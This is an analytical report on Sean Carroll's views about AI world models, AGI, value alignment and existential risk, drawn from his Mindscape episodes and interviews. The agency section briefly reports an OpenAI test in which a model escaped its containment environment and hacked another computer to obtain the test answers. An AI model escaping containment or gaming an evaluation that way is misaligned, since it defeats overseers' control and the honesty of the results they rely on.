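# Sean Carroll's views on artificial general intelligence and existential risk

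## Who Sean Carroll is and what he said about AI before ChatGPT

Sean Carroll is an American physicist and philosopher at Johns Hopkins University. He works on quantum mechanics, gravity and cosmology, and writes books on physics and philosophy for general readers. He also hosts Mindscape, a weekly podcast on which he interviews scholars from many fields and occasionally speaks alone. He is not an AI researcher, but he has talked about artificial intelligence in public since at least 2019, and he devoted a solo episode to it in November 2023. Carroll (2023) defended speaking outside his field by arguing that everyone should have opinions about everything, as long as they hold them no more firmly than their knowledge allows.

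Mindscape runs a monthly Ask Me Anything (AMA) episode, in which Carroll answers questions from listeners who pay to support the show. He receives far more questions than he can answer, and according to the notes for the June *AMA* (2022), he picks mainly by whether he has anything interesting to say. We can therefore infer little about his views on AI from an AMA that doesn't cover it.

Interviewers say many things they don't believe, so this report takes Carroll's views from his solo podcast episodes, AMA answers, guest appearances on other people's shows and published writing. It excludes what his guests say, even when he doesn't challenge it, and questions he asks to keep a conversation moving. In *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense* (October 2019), for example, Carroll told Mitchell, a computer scientist, that he wanted to be "the deep learning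 proponent instead of skeptic for the purposes of conversation". His introductions to guest episodes are harder to classify because he speaks in his own voice but often to explain the guest's argument. In *Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense* (February 2022), he ended a series of claims with "at least that's what Gary would say". Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of mainstream AI research.

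### The main terms

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. It is a neural network, made of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a numerical weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. During training, the network receives passages from a huge body of writing and predicts the next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct prediction more likely. After many repetitions, the network can produce fluent prose. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, to make it helpful and less likely to produce offensive text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was an early LLM that drew wide attention. OpenAI brought the technology to the general public when it released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

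Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with broad, human-level ability. Carroll uses the term more narrowly, for AI that is "specifically human-like in capacities and tendencies". A machine that could do every office job but had nothing resembling human drives would be AGI by the usual definition, but arguably not by his. He uses "existential risk" to mean a risk that could lead to human extinction, which excludes disasters that some people would survive.

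### Why he thinks machine intelligence is possible

Carroll is a physicalist, meaning he thinks everything, including the mind, is physical. He therefore sees nothing in reasoning or consciousness that a computer could not in principle duplicate. This conclusion doesn't follow from physicalism alone, because someone could accept that minds are physical and still hold that only living tissue produces them. Carroll assumes that an artificial system could reproduce whatever matters about a mind, and he states this more than he argues for it.

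He already held this view in 2019. When Mitchell said she thought of people as "kind of fancy machines", Carroll answered that he was on board. He gave a fuller account that year on the podcast of Lex Fridman, an AI researcher, but the recorder died partway through and roughly two thirds of the conversation is lost. In the surviving part (*Transcript for Sean Carroll*), Fridman asked whether the universe is a kind of computational device. Carroll said no. He said that information processing happens in the universe, but that a computer is a general-purpose machine that one can ask different questions, whereas the universe happens only once.

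Fridman then suggested that if the brain is just a small part of a world that unfolds by rules, nothing should stop people from building arbitrarily great intelligences. Carroll did not respond to this directly, but said that intelligence is tricky and that he had no definition of it offhand. He was more definite about artificial consciousness. He thought it was possible in principle, but did not believe anyone was about to create it, because people understand so little about consciousness. He added that he did not know much about how close the field had come.

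Fridman countered that consciousness might turn out to be easy, something people more or less fake with one another. Carroll liked the idea and brought up experiments by Kate Darling, an earlier Mindscape guest, in which people react badly to simple animal-like robots that appear to be in pain. He said people are tempted to object that the robot's pain is only electrons moving around, but human pain is too. He could easily picture a range of machines between those robots and a person that would fail a strict test of consciousness but still walk and talk as if they were conscious. There might never be a day when someone announces a conscious machine, because people would "creep up on it" instead. Carroll was more relaxed about imitation here than in 2023, when he insisted that sounding human is no evidence of thinking like one.

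### Games, data and common sense

Much of the argument about AI in these years concerned deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on large amounts of data. This method had produced systems that recognized speech and images and beat the best human Go players. Researchers disagreed about whether more data would also give machines common sense, such as knowing that a glass does not fall through a table, or whether designers would have to build some of it in. Mitchell and Marcus both thought data alone was unlikely to be enough.

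Carroll leaned toward building some knowledge into machines. He told Mitchell that he was "not very sympathetic" to researchers who regard this as cheating. Common sense is secretly very useful, he said, and training on huge data sets "won't necessarily get you there". He had earlier suggested to Fridman that a program for recognizing the digit 3 might do better if it understood the concept of three, and Fridman thought this was a terrible idea. (The exchange is not in the surviving recording, so we have only Carroll's retelling.) He suggested a compromise to Mitchell, in which designers would teach machines some "metaphysics", such as objects and cause and effect, and let them discover from experience facts like the number of dimensions of space.

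By 2022 Carroll was somewhat firmer. Marcus argued that machines need a starting framework of space, time, causality and enduring objects. Carroll replied that the problem was even harder than that, because a machine must also know what things are for and what people value. For example, a household robot told to put away everything in the living room should not saw up the sofa. He thought he agreed with Marcus that computers would not learn all this from correlations.

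Carroll was not impressed that computers could beat people at board games. In 2019 he called chess and Go "the most obvious places where computers should be able to beat us", and compared them to taking cube roots. He was impressed that humans, who are so poor at calculation, can play these games well at all. He thought soccer or baseball would be different. Mitchell pointed out that this was easy to say in hindsight, since many very smart people in the 1960s and 1970s had believed that a computer playing chess like a grandmaster would mean AI was solved. Carroll conceded that he should have written his skeptical book years earlier.

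The joke raised the question of how far such successes carry over to other tasks. In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* (April 2020), Carroll grouped Go with finding a driving route, because both have explicit rules and a finite set of possibilities. He contrasted them with driving a car and writing a poem. Two years later he told Marcus that a champion program would adapt badly if someone changed the rules slightly, whereas a human player would adjust fairly quickly. Marcus largely agreed, though he noted that the program could start over and learn the new game.

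Carroll's most developed argument from this period comes from the history of astronomy. He had made it in a published reply to the journalist Chris Anderson, who had written that science could do without theory if it had enough data, and he repeated it to Marcus. Tycho Brahe collected many observations of the planets, and Johannes Kepler found regularities in them and turned these into useful rules. Isaac Newton then explained why Kepler's rules held, and people could reason confidently beyond the original data only once they had that explanation. Carroll worried that deep learning had made people "too good these days at being Tycho and Kepler", and that real understanding would have to wait for a simple set of underlying rules. Marcus thought this was unfair to Kepler, who had worked out the form of his answer himself, while most programs for scientific discovery choose from forms that their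 designers supply. He said that even reaching Kepler's level would be progress.

### Machines that talk

Carroll told Mitchell that whenever he saw a report of a computer passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking with it, he would read the transcripts and shake his head that anyone had been fooled. But he also wondered whether we overestimate how complicated people are. Perhaps many of them have a fairly limited set of things they would say in a given situation, which a machine could mimic in the foreseeable future. He borrowed from the novelist Iain Banks the idea of a compact record of what a person would typically say, which friends could keep talking to after the person died. He granted that it would not actually fool anyone, but it did not seem to him "crazily unreachable", which was a good guess given what chatbots were like in 2019.

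In February 2022, Carroll said he was less impressed with GPT-3's results than many people seemed to be. He had thought of interviewing it on Mindscape with a synthetic voice, but dropped the plan when he learned that it had no memory of the previous question. "After five minutes, it becomes highly un-amusing," he said. He asked Marcus why one couldn't simply add a memory, and Marcus answered that the system's whole foundation was wrong for it, since it keeps no record of the things it is talking about. For conversation, however, a program can simply feed the earlier exchanges back to the model with each new question, as ChatGPT did before the end of that year.

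### Risk

Carroll's clearest remark on AI risk before ChatGPT was sympathetic to those worried about it. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had warned about superintelligent machines taking over, and many working researchers had dismissed them. Carroll told Mitchell in 2019 that he did not find the dismissals "especially convincing", because people immersed in the daily difficulties of a field can miss the possibility of something big. He did not go as far as endorsing the warnings, and a few minutes later he was just as doubtful about the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of runaway progress, saying that nature contains almost no true exponential curves and that most apparent ones flatten off or decay.

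He also had more immediate concerns. When Mitchell brought up mass surveillance, Carroll said it seemed "basically inevitable". He also worried that lenders could become so good at predicting defaults that they would turn away people who had never defaulted. He asked how that would differ from treating someone as a burglar because a computer predicts they will commit a burglary.

The longest discussion of catastrophe is with Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Russell fears that a very capable machine will pursue an objective that people have specified badly. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behavior. In his introduction, Carroll called the mismatch of goals a "looming problem" that everybody knows about, and explained that programmers find it very hard to say precisely what they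 want. He was introducing Russell's book, so the phrase is only modest evidence of his own view. But in the conversation itself he said he was completely on Russell's side in thinking that AI has no natural tendency to benefit humans.

Carroll was less satisfied with the account of how the harm would come about, and asked more than once what a superintelligent AI would physically be and what it would do to us. Russell compared it to the fossil fuel industry, an "algorithm" that maximizes profit and damages the planet while nobody manages to stop it. Carroll objected that nobody would call this superintelligent, since it has no self-awareness and is only doing its job. He suggested that when people say "superintelligent", they imagine something that knows what it is doing and wants to do it. Russell thought this was anthropomorphism. His argument requires only a system that is very good at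 reaching its objective, whether or not it reflects on anything, so Carroll's objection does not apply to it.

When Carroll interviewed Marcus in 2022, existential risk came up only near the end. Carroll asked whether Marcus shared the worry about it, said that giving AIs values recognizable to us is "a tricky situation", and offered no opinion of his own.

### How well his own recollection holds up

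In November 2023 Carroll said that "10 years ago or whatever" he would have said that he was not "super skeptical" about AI, that he knew progress had been slower than people had hoped, and that he "didn't have strong opinions" either way. This describes his attitude in about 2013, so the conversations of 2019 to 2022 are only indirect evidence of its accuracy.

The four conversations support the first part reasonably well. Carroll thought machine intelligence was possible, took seriously the idea that machines could convincingly imitate people before any could, and did not dismiss the warnings about superintelligence. The second part is only half right for these years. He seems to have had no firm view on when human-level AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, and he gave no date or probability in any of the conversations. But he had an opinion by 2019 on whether data alone would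 produce understanding, and he expressed it more firmly in 2022.

In the same 2023 passage, Carroll also said skeptics used to reason that human-sounding AI must be a long way off because the brain does something complicated that nobody knows how to reproduce. He said language models had proved this conclusion wrong. His own argument to Fridman about consciousness had the same form, although its conclusion may still be correct.

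This evidence is thin because it consists of one interview with most of the recording missing and three in which he was the interviewer. The AMAs of those years are the most likely place to find something firmer, especially on risk, since he said in 2023 that frequent listeners already knew his take on it. His 2015 essay on thinking machines for the website Edge and his 2016 book *The Big Picture* would be closer sources for the period he was recalling.

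## Whether language models understand the world

In his November 2023 solo episode, Carroll argued that LLMs do not model the world, which he called the most important of his four points about them. A world model is an internal representation of how things are that a system can use to reason about new situations. For example, if someone asks whether to stack a table on a cup or a cup on a table, you can picture the objects and see which pile would fall. Carroll granted that LLMs usually get questions like this right, but he denied that they do it by representing tables and cups.

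Carroll pointed out that developers train LLMs to produce text that people find plausible, and that no step in training explicitly requires them to represent anything. Building a model of the world may be the best way to produce such text, and LLMs may have done this without being instructed to. Carroll said this would be remarkable, meaning that it would be important if true, not that it was impossible. But he thought the claim needed evidence, and that sensible answers were no evidence because training rewards sounding sensible whether or not an LLM has a world model.

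When Carroll asked GPT to design a philosophy course, the first reading it listed was an overview by the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in the *Oxford Companion to Naturalism*. It sounded perfect, but neither the overview nor the book exists. Another suggestion was good enough that he added it to his course. He thought both suggestions came from the same process, which produces words that tend to go together and is often right because its training text is often right.

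Much of Carroll's argument depends on the claim that it would be surprising for a language model to have a world model. He had heard a reply to that claim earlier in the year, when he interviewed Raphaël Millière, a philosopher then at Columbia University, in *Raphaël Millière on How Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. Millière compared training to evolution. Evolution selects for reproductive success, he argued, but it would be a mistake to conclude that two people in conversation are not really thinking. Likewise, "predicting the next word" describes what training rewards and doesn't specify what a network has to learn to predict well across fiction, encyclopedias and social media.

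Carroll agreed that a system could be intelligent and still only predict words. He said it would be "weird" if an LLM could not infer some things about the world, since people with experience of the world wrote its training text. He counted such inference as "a kind of understanding". By November he was treating the idea that LLMs have a world model as the surprising hypothesis. These positions are compatible if picking up facts about the world is different from having a model one can reason with, but he did not explain how the two differ.

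### Four questions for ChatGPT and GPT-4

Carroll therefore looked for questions that a system would get wrong if it only strung likely words together. Such questions are hard to find, because people have already written about almost everything. He described four attempts, two with ChatGPT and two with GPT-4, then OpenAI's more advanced model.

The first was a disguised version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the original, experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and flip a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads, or twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. Each time, they ask her how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Some philosophers say one half, because she has learned nothing new, while others say one third, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads.

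When Carroll described the puzzle without naming it, ChatGPT identified it and gave both standard answers. He then changed the two wakings to three and added quantum mechanics and transporter machines, which had no bearing on the problem. This time ChatGPT attempted an answer but did not connect the question with Sleeping Beauty. Carroll inferred that it was responding to the wording and not to the structure, though he called this only "a tiny, tiny amount of evidence". It may not be even that, because he did not report what the answer was. Someone who had never heard of the puzzle could solve the new version without naming it. (By the second school's reasoning, the chance of heads would now be one quarter.)

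Next he asked ChatGPT whether he would hurt himself by picking up, with bare hands, a cast-iron skillet that he had used yesterday to bake a pizza at 500 degrees. The skillet has had a day to cool, so the answer is no. ChatGPT answered yes, converted the temperature to Celsius and listed the degrees of burn. Carroll attributed the mistake to the word "yesterday" appearing among words that usually accompany warnings about burns. Some people told him that they would have gotten it wrong too. He replied that ChatGPT, unlike a person, does not make mistakes out of laziness, so we can learn something about how it works from its errors. This is the cleanest of the four tests, because nobody disputes the right answer, which depends on a single physical fact.

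The third question, for GPT-4, was whether the product of two integers becomes more likely to be prime as the integers get larger. A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself, so the product of two whole numbers greater than 1 is never prime. GPT-4 answered that the product is very unlikely to be prime and becomes even less likely to be prime as the numbers grow. Carroll concluded that GPT-4 could use the word "prime" without understanding what makes a number prime.

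He admitted that he should have excluded 0 and 1, but this matters more than he allowed. If we pick two numbers at random from 1 to 10, their product is prime in 8 of the 100 possible cases, such as 1 × 7. If we pick from 1 to 100, it is prime in only 50 of 10,000 cases. GPT-4's first statement was therefore correct if we read the question literally. The rest of its answer was worse. It correctly stated that the product of two integers greater than 1 cannot be prime, but failed to apply this fact and concluded that such products are "almost always" not prime, especially for larger numbers.

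### The chessboard with joined edges

Carroll found his last example "completely convincing". He asked GPT-4 to imagine chess on a board whose opposite edges join, so that a piece can move off the top and come back on at the bottom, and asked whether White or Black would generally win. GPT-4 discussed White's usual advantage from moving first, the new strategies players would need and the lack of data about such games, and concluded that the result would probably depend on how well the players adapted. Carroll called this "highly sophisticated nonsense". The bottom row touches the top row, so the two kings, on e1 and e8, start next to each other. He said that White captures Black's king on the first move.

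Listeners pointed out that White's king is under attack too. On e1, it now touches d8 and f8 at the corners, so Black's queen on d8 and bishop on f8 both attack it diagonally. Black's knight on g8 is also a knight's move away. In ordinary chess, a player whose king is under attack must end the attack at once, and kings are never captured. White cannot capture or block all three attackers in one move, and the king has no safe square because White's own pieces fill the squares on one side of it and Black's king guards the queen and bishop on the other. White is therefore in checkmate before the first move. White's pieces attack Black's king in the same way, and no legal chess game can reach a position with both kings under attack, so one listener called the starting position illegal. Carroll's answer is right only if the players drop the rules about check and the first to capture a king wins.

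GPT-4 still failed the test. Under any of these rules, a good answer has to start from the fact that the two back rows touch, and its reply left that out. But Carroll's own answer was wrong under the ordinary rules, and he certainly has a world model. He pictured the board well enough to see that White attacks Black's king, but missed that Black also attacks White's. A mistake about an unfamiliar situation is therefore weaker evidence against a world model than he took it to be. His error also means that he might have marked a correct reply as a failure.

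### Better tests and a clearer standard

Carroll said that none of his examples was definitive. They are a small sample, and he did not report asking any question repeatedly or trying it on people. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an episode of *Quanta* magazine's podcast (Strogatz and Levin, 2026), Melanie Mitchell discussed how to do such tests properly. She described Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. A psychologist found that the horse failed when it could not see the questioner, or when the questioner did not know the answer, because it was reading people's faces. Mitchell recommends control experiments of this kind, new variations on each question and close study of failures.

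Carroll did well on the last two. A control for the skillet question would be to ask it many times about a pan used five minutes ago, yesterday and last year, and see whether the answers change when they should. Mitchell also distinguishes performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, which is what it is able to do. We cannot tell from a single wrong answer whether GPT-4 lacked the concept of a prime number or had it and failed to use it.

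The standard for passing is also unclear. Carroll first described a world model as a set of statements, such as "space is three-dimensional", that one could find somewhere inside the program. A few minutes later he conceded that a model might be implicit in the network's many connections. At other points he denied only that LLMs model the world the way people do. That could be true even if LLMs have very good world models. One listener complained that Carroll sometimes seemed to require a physicist's understanding and sometimes only the ability to picture a board, and asked whether he recognized any levels in between.

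A more direct approach is to look inside the network. Researchers can train a second, simpler program to read a particular kind of information from the network's internal activity. If this works, the network contains the information but may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can alter the activity and check whether the output changes as expected. Millière told Carroll that researchers had used the first method to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from language models. He also described work by Ellie Pavlick of Brown University, which found that the relations among color words inside a model resemble the relations among the colors themselves.

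In the best-known experiment of this kind, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, its predicted moves changed to match. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that Meta's Llama 2 models encode the approximate locations of real places (*Language Models Represent Space and Time*, 2023). Both papers came out before Carroll's solo episode, in which he acknowledged that researchers disagreed but said he saw no evidence of a world model.

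Later work is more favorable to Carroll. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces involved, it did not arrive at Newton's law of gravity. To use Carroll's favorite example from astronomy, the network could describe the orbits, as Kepler did, but did not find the law that Newton used to explain them.

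These results suggest that a network can represent parts of the world accurately and still lack the rules needed to handle unfamiliar cases. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, had made a similar point to Carroll in June 2024. Carroll asked him whether LLMs succeed by implicitly modeling the world, by tracking how often words occur together, or whether these are the same thing. Chollet answered "somewhere in between". He said an LLM has a model of how meanings relate to one another, which partly overlaps with a person's model of the world but does not extend nearly as far beyond familiar situations. He described the LLM as a huge store of small programs for transforming text. Given a question, it either retrieves one that fits or blends several, so it can write like a Shakespearean pirate even if nobody has done so before.

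Chollet's account explains errors like the one about the skillet. Early versions of ChatGPT, he said, would answer that one kilogram of steel weighs the same as two kilograms of feathers, because a well-known riddle uses one kilogram of each. Developers fixed such errors one at a time, but a small change to another familiar puzzle would still cause a failure. Carroll was already saying that LLMs are superb at combining things in their training data and weaker outside it, an idea he noted was not original to him. Chollet added a way to measure this weakness, the ARC test, which consists of new logic puzzles. Carroll reported scores of about 80 percent for people and 0 to 30 percent for LLMs. OpenAI's o3 model nearly closed this gap in December 2024, when it scored 76 percent.

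### The argument from mistakes

In the February 2025 AMA on Mindscape, a listener asked whether Carroll's objection rested on a deep principle or on intuition. Carroll said he had no proof. He was open to the possibility that an LLM might have developed a model of the world, and the ability to reason about what would happen if things were different, as the best way to give sensible answers. But he saw no reason why this had to happen and no sign of it in the data. He said LLMs were clearly improving, but their failures were "precisely the type you would expect" from systems without real human intelligence. New evidence could change his mind, he said, but "I just haven't seen it yet".

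This makes the type of mistake more important than the number. The test is reasonable, but it works only if nothing else explains the mistakes, and Carroll did not give an example in this answer. A favorite example of his was that LLMs miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". When he raised it in August 2026 with Chandra Sripada, a professor of philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan, Sripada replied that LLMs receive text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and rarely work with single letters. The mistake comes from the form of the input and is weak evidence of how the model reasons.

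Carroll then gave an example of an error that tokens do not explain. Someone who lives 500 feet from a car wash wants to get their car washed and asks whether to walk or drive. He said that LLMs recommend walking because it is so close, and overlook that the car has to be there. Sripada had not heard the question before and admitted that he had been about to say "walk" too. One person's slip proves little, but it counts against the claim that such mistakes are foreign to human thinking. In both the car wash and hot pan questions, the wrong answer follows a familiar pattern (short distances are for walking, hot pans burn) and misses a detail that should change it.

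### Why people were easy to imitate

Carroll considered the real discovery about LLMs to be that they can sound so much like people without thinking as people do. In 2023 he could think of two explanations for this puzzle. The first, which he had already suggested to Mitchell in 2019, is that people are simpler than they look, so a fairly short table of responses would cover most of our dealings with one another. The second is that people are complex but talk and write on autopilot most of the time, using their full abilities only in special circumstances.

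Carroll said that either explanation could be right. The second fits his test results better, because it predicts that questions that expose an LLM will exist but be rare. He also thought it made evolutionary sense, since thinking uses energy and a brain that saved energy would have an advantage.

Both explanations assume that LLMs produce human-sounding text by non-human means. Sripada argued that this assumption is largely wrong, and that LLMs are our "cognitive cousins". As part of his evidence, he said that AI models share several quirks with people: both stumble over the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell", remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and find a green L quickly among red Ls but slowly if there are green Ts as well. Psychologists know some of the mechanisms that cause these effects in people, so he thinks that similar mechanisms are probably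 at work in the models.

Sripada put more weight on psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. His laboratory gave a small language model, Gemma 2B, the sentence "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is", for which the automatic answer is "red". The researchers then added a rule that swapped red and blue. They found that some pathways in the network pushed toward the automatic answer and others applied the rule. Making the rule very long weakened the pathways that applied it, much as it would overload a person. The model was trained only to predict the next word, so Sripada concluded that prediction alone can produce this division.

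He explained the resemblance with an idea from the researchers Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins. Very hard, general problems have few solutions, unlike easy ones, so systems that solve them are likely to do so in similar ways. Sripada added that the design of LLMs narrows the options further. The models keep a running internal state and make small changes to it when certain conditions hold, as the mind does in a long-standing psychological theory. Carroll asked whether LLMs had therefore reinvented human strategies, and Sripada said that in this case engineers had built the structure in.

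Carroll found Sripada "very persuasive". In his introduction to the episode, Carroll said Sripada had made a really good case that LLMs have rediscovered human ways of thinking "in an important set of ways", and that the conversation had "shifted my credences in important ways". He added that further evidence could shift them back, and that none of this makes LLMs conscious.

The evidence bears more directly on whether LLMs think like people than on whether they model the world. A network could have a human-like memory for lists and still have no model of how skillets cool. Sripada's comments about unfamiliar rules are the most relevant part. He believes LLMs have a general ability to work out a new pattern from the text they are given, without any change to their weights. Chollet had told Carroll in 2024 that this is a misconception, and that the model only retrieves a rule it has already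 stored. If Sripada is right, LLMs can do some of the reasoning about new situations that Carroll's four questions were meant to show they can't do. The crayon experiment doesn't settle the disagreement, because swapping two colors is simple enough to be a stored rule.

Sripada said that he had deliberately leaned to one side and had not settled the argument. He also volunteered that, by his estimate, a child needs about 100 million words or word pieces to become fluent, while an LLM needs 100 to 300 billion, and he called this difference an embarrassment for his position. He thinks the two may still end up with similar minds, and that a few design changes might close the gap.

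## Why he doubts that AGI is near

Carroll recorded his solo episode about a week after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Rumors were spreading that Q-Star, an unreleased OpenAI program, was close to AGI. Carroll called claims that anyone was close to AGI "completely wrong, extremely wrong, not just a little bit wrong". He thought it "hilariously unlikely" that Q-Star or any competitor would prove to be AGI "in the human way of being", and he did not expect AGI "anytime soon". He gave no date, and he admitted that it was perhaps foolhardy to speak just then, since new products might make everything he said obsolete within weeks.

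How much Carroll's doubt rules out depends on what AGI means. He said that the people who expect AGI soon understand AI well enough, but that he disagrees with them about general intelligence. He requires AGI to be human-like in its tendencies as well as its abilities, whereas OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. By September 2026, Sous (2026) had referred in passing, in *Is Physics Dead?*, to "a model good enough to be declared artificial general intelligence" while discussing the model's low scores on physics tests.

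Carroll's argument contains two claims. The first is that LLMs lack certain abilities, such as modeling the world or having the insights that frontier research requires. This conflicts with forecasts of what AI will soon do, and better performance could refute it. The second is that nothing without the drives of a living thing has general intelligence, which no performance could refute. This second claim doesn't conflict with the forecasts, since it concerns what to call the resulting AI. Carroll came close to granting this when he said that developers may not want to give an LLM goals and motivations, and "maybe that's fine".

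### Intelligence as a means of staying alive

Carroll's reason for including drives comes from biology. A living body has to work to stay different from its surroundings, keeping its temperature, energy and much else within limits, a process called homeostasis. Following the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, a former Mindscape guest, Carroll treats feelings as signals that something in this internal state needs correcting. Cold makes us look for warmth and hunger makes us look for food, and he thinks boredom and anxiety work the same way. Natural selection favored creatures whose feelings kept them alive long enough to reproduce. In his view, human thought developed as part of this system, so intelligence serves to regulate an organism.

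Carroll concludes that LLMs have no feelings or goals because they have no bodily state to keep within limits. His favorite example is that ChatGPT does not get annoyed when he opens it and asks nothing, whereas his students would soon become annoyed or worried if he sat in front of them in silence. He can switch off his computer and resume the conversation a day later, and ChatGPT "would not know". A developer could easily make the program complain after ten minutes of silence, but Carroll would call that "fake motivation", because real annoyance is part of how a person works all the time rather than a routine that runs occasionally.

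The example is accurate, but it proves less than he wants. An LLM computes only when it has text to process, so nothing is running between messages that could get annoyed. A person in dreamless sleep isn't annoyed by waiting either, and we don't conclude that they lack intelligence when awake. Developers also choose to have the model pause, and can instead run it in a continuous loop.

A larger difficulty is that something can have an ability without having the purpose for which that ability evolved. Birds evolved flight because it helped them survive, but airplanes fly without trying to survive. One listener raised a related objection in the comments on the episode, arguing that evolution gave people goals as a by-product of selecting for reproduction, so training could give an LLM goals too, such as sounding smart. Carroll could answer that a starving animal dies, whereas nothing goes wrong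 for an LLM if it sounds stupid. That difference is real, but it matters much more to whether an LLM cares about anything than to what it can do.

Carroll's argument would be stronger if he could show that a system without drives must be worse at some kind of thinking, perhaps choosing what to think about. People often start on a new problem because they are curious or because something bothers them, and a system without drives may have no reason to start. Carroll did not make this connection, though he said in 2026 that LLMs are bad at coming up with new problems.

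Carroll does not think biology is a permanent barrier. He suggested that researchers could put AIs in robot bodies, let them compete, and have the successful ones pass on their characteristics while the others die. In 2023 he complained that nobody had tried very hard to do anything like this.

### Why an instruction is not a value

Carroll applies the same reasoning to values. AI researchers often speak of "value alignment", meaning making sure that powerful AI systems have values compatible with ours. A standard example of failure is an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and converts the whole world into paperclips. Carroll replied that telling an AI to make paperclips does not give it a value, because "values are not instructions you can't help but follow."

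This view draws on his moral constructivism, which holds that people build a morality by starting from feelings and preferences about how things should be and making them more systematic and consistent. People have these inclinations because they are living creatures. Constructivists regard moral truths as neither arbitrary nor out in the world to be discovered. On this account, an LLM lacks the feelings and preferences needed to build a morality. Carroll thought its conversation was no better evidence of values than of a world model. When he asked GPT whether it had values, it said no. He agreed but gave the answer little weight, since he suspected that its training had produced that too.

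He did not object to the work done under the name "value alignment". He said that if the aim is to stop AI from doing things we don't want, people should call it "AI safety", because talking about values is "making a mistake at step zero".

People will not accept this argument if they think that moral truths exist independently of us, or that a value is just a stable tendency to prefer some outcomes to others. The new name is also less specific. "AI safety" usually covers accidents and deliberate misuse as well, while "alignment" refers to the narrower problem of a system that pursues something other than what people intended. That problem remains under either name, because the paperclip machine is just as dangerous if it is following an instruction as if it values paperclips.

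### Dogs, bacteria and AI agents

In the August 2026 AMA on Mindscape, a listener asked what makes something an agent, and whether an LLM is more like a thermostat or a dog. Carroll proposed a minimum standard, which he said was not very rigorous, that an agent has goals or preferences and can think about how to achieve them. A ball rolling down a hill does not look for another way down if you block it, but if you block a dog, you can see it "thinking a little bit about how to do better". By this standard he counted dogs as agents, but not LLMs, thermostats, bacteria or viruses.

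Many AI systems in 2026 do look for another way when something blocks them. Typically, an LLM proposes an action, such as running a program, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text. If the action fails, the LLM reads the error message and proposes something else. Earlier in the same episode, Carroll had described a test that OpenAI ran on a model with some of its safeguards switched off. The model got out of the environment meant to contain it and found the answers to the test by hacking into another computer. He told the story to illustrate human carelessness, but it is also an example of an LLM doing what he said LLMs can't do.

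These systems do not do it reliably. Sous writes that during a research project they still drift, forget what they have established and often struggle to find the next useful step. But Carroll set a low standard, since he said even the dog does not think very cleverly.

The remaining requirement is having goals. Carroll could reply that the goals of these systems belong to other people, since OpenAI wanted the test answered and the model had no stake in it. But a sheepdog also gets its task from someone else, and it is still an agent. The difference has to be that the dog has needs of its own, such as food and company, which give it a reason to do the task. So the reply depends on the argument from homeostasis, which would allow an AI system to be extremely good at getting around obstacles without being an agent. If we reject that argument, his standard of August 2026 already admits some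 of the systems he meant to exclude.

### Consciousness

Another listener asked about research by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company's researchers had found a small set of patterns inside an LLM that let it work with a concept without writing it down, and had suggested that this might amount to "access consciousness". A system has access consciousness if information is available to it for reasoning, reporting and guiding what it does. Philosophers distinguish this from phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it feels like to be that being, for example when it is in pain. The listener thought that Carroll had so far denied only the phenomenal kind.

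Carroll, who had not read the paper in detail, denied both. As he understood the research, one can measure something like an emotional state in an LLM, such as agitation or calm, and use it to predict what sort of answer the model will give. He found this interesting, but thought that words like "agitated" were "doing all the lifting". He compared the reasoning to that of a man who writes "I'm alive" on a sheet of paper, photocopies it and concludes from the copy that the machine is alive. He was reluctant to make the comparison because he thinks people usually misuse it.

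The photocopier comparison is a good reply to anyone who believes an LLM is conscious because it says so, but a poor reply to this research, which draws its evidence from the model's internal activity. Unlike a photocopier, an LLM has internal states that represent the text it is given and affect what it does next, and access consciousness depends on how a system uses its information. Carroll could have argued that an LLM's use of information is too limited to qualify, but he didn't. He did concede that academics have done a bad job of saying in advance what would count as consciousness in a computer. Without such a standard, his reasons don't justify so confident a "no" about access consciousness.

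In the December 2026 AMA on Mindscape, David Reichert asked a natural question about Carroll's biological arguments: even if entropy and the direction of time matter for consciousness in living things, is there a strong reason to make them a condition for consciousness in machines?

### AI in mathematics and physics

The claim that LLMs lack abilities is easier to check, because Carroll said what he expected them to achieve in science. In 2023 he pointed out that they had not produced any good new scientific theories. He said that an LLM asked about dark matter would repeat what people had already said, because it had learned from their words. He suspected that LLMs might not become good at the insights needed for cutting-edge research "at any reasonable timescale", but added, "Or maybe they do, I don't know." He also limited the point to systems that look for patterns in existing text, and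 allowed that a different or hybrid approach might do better.

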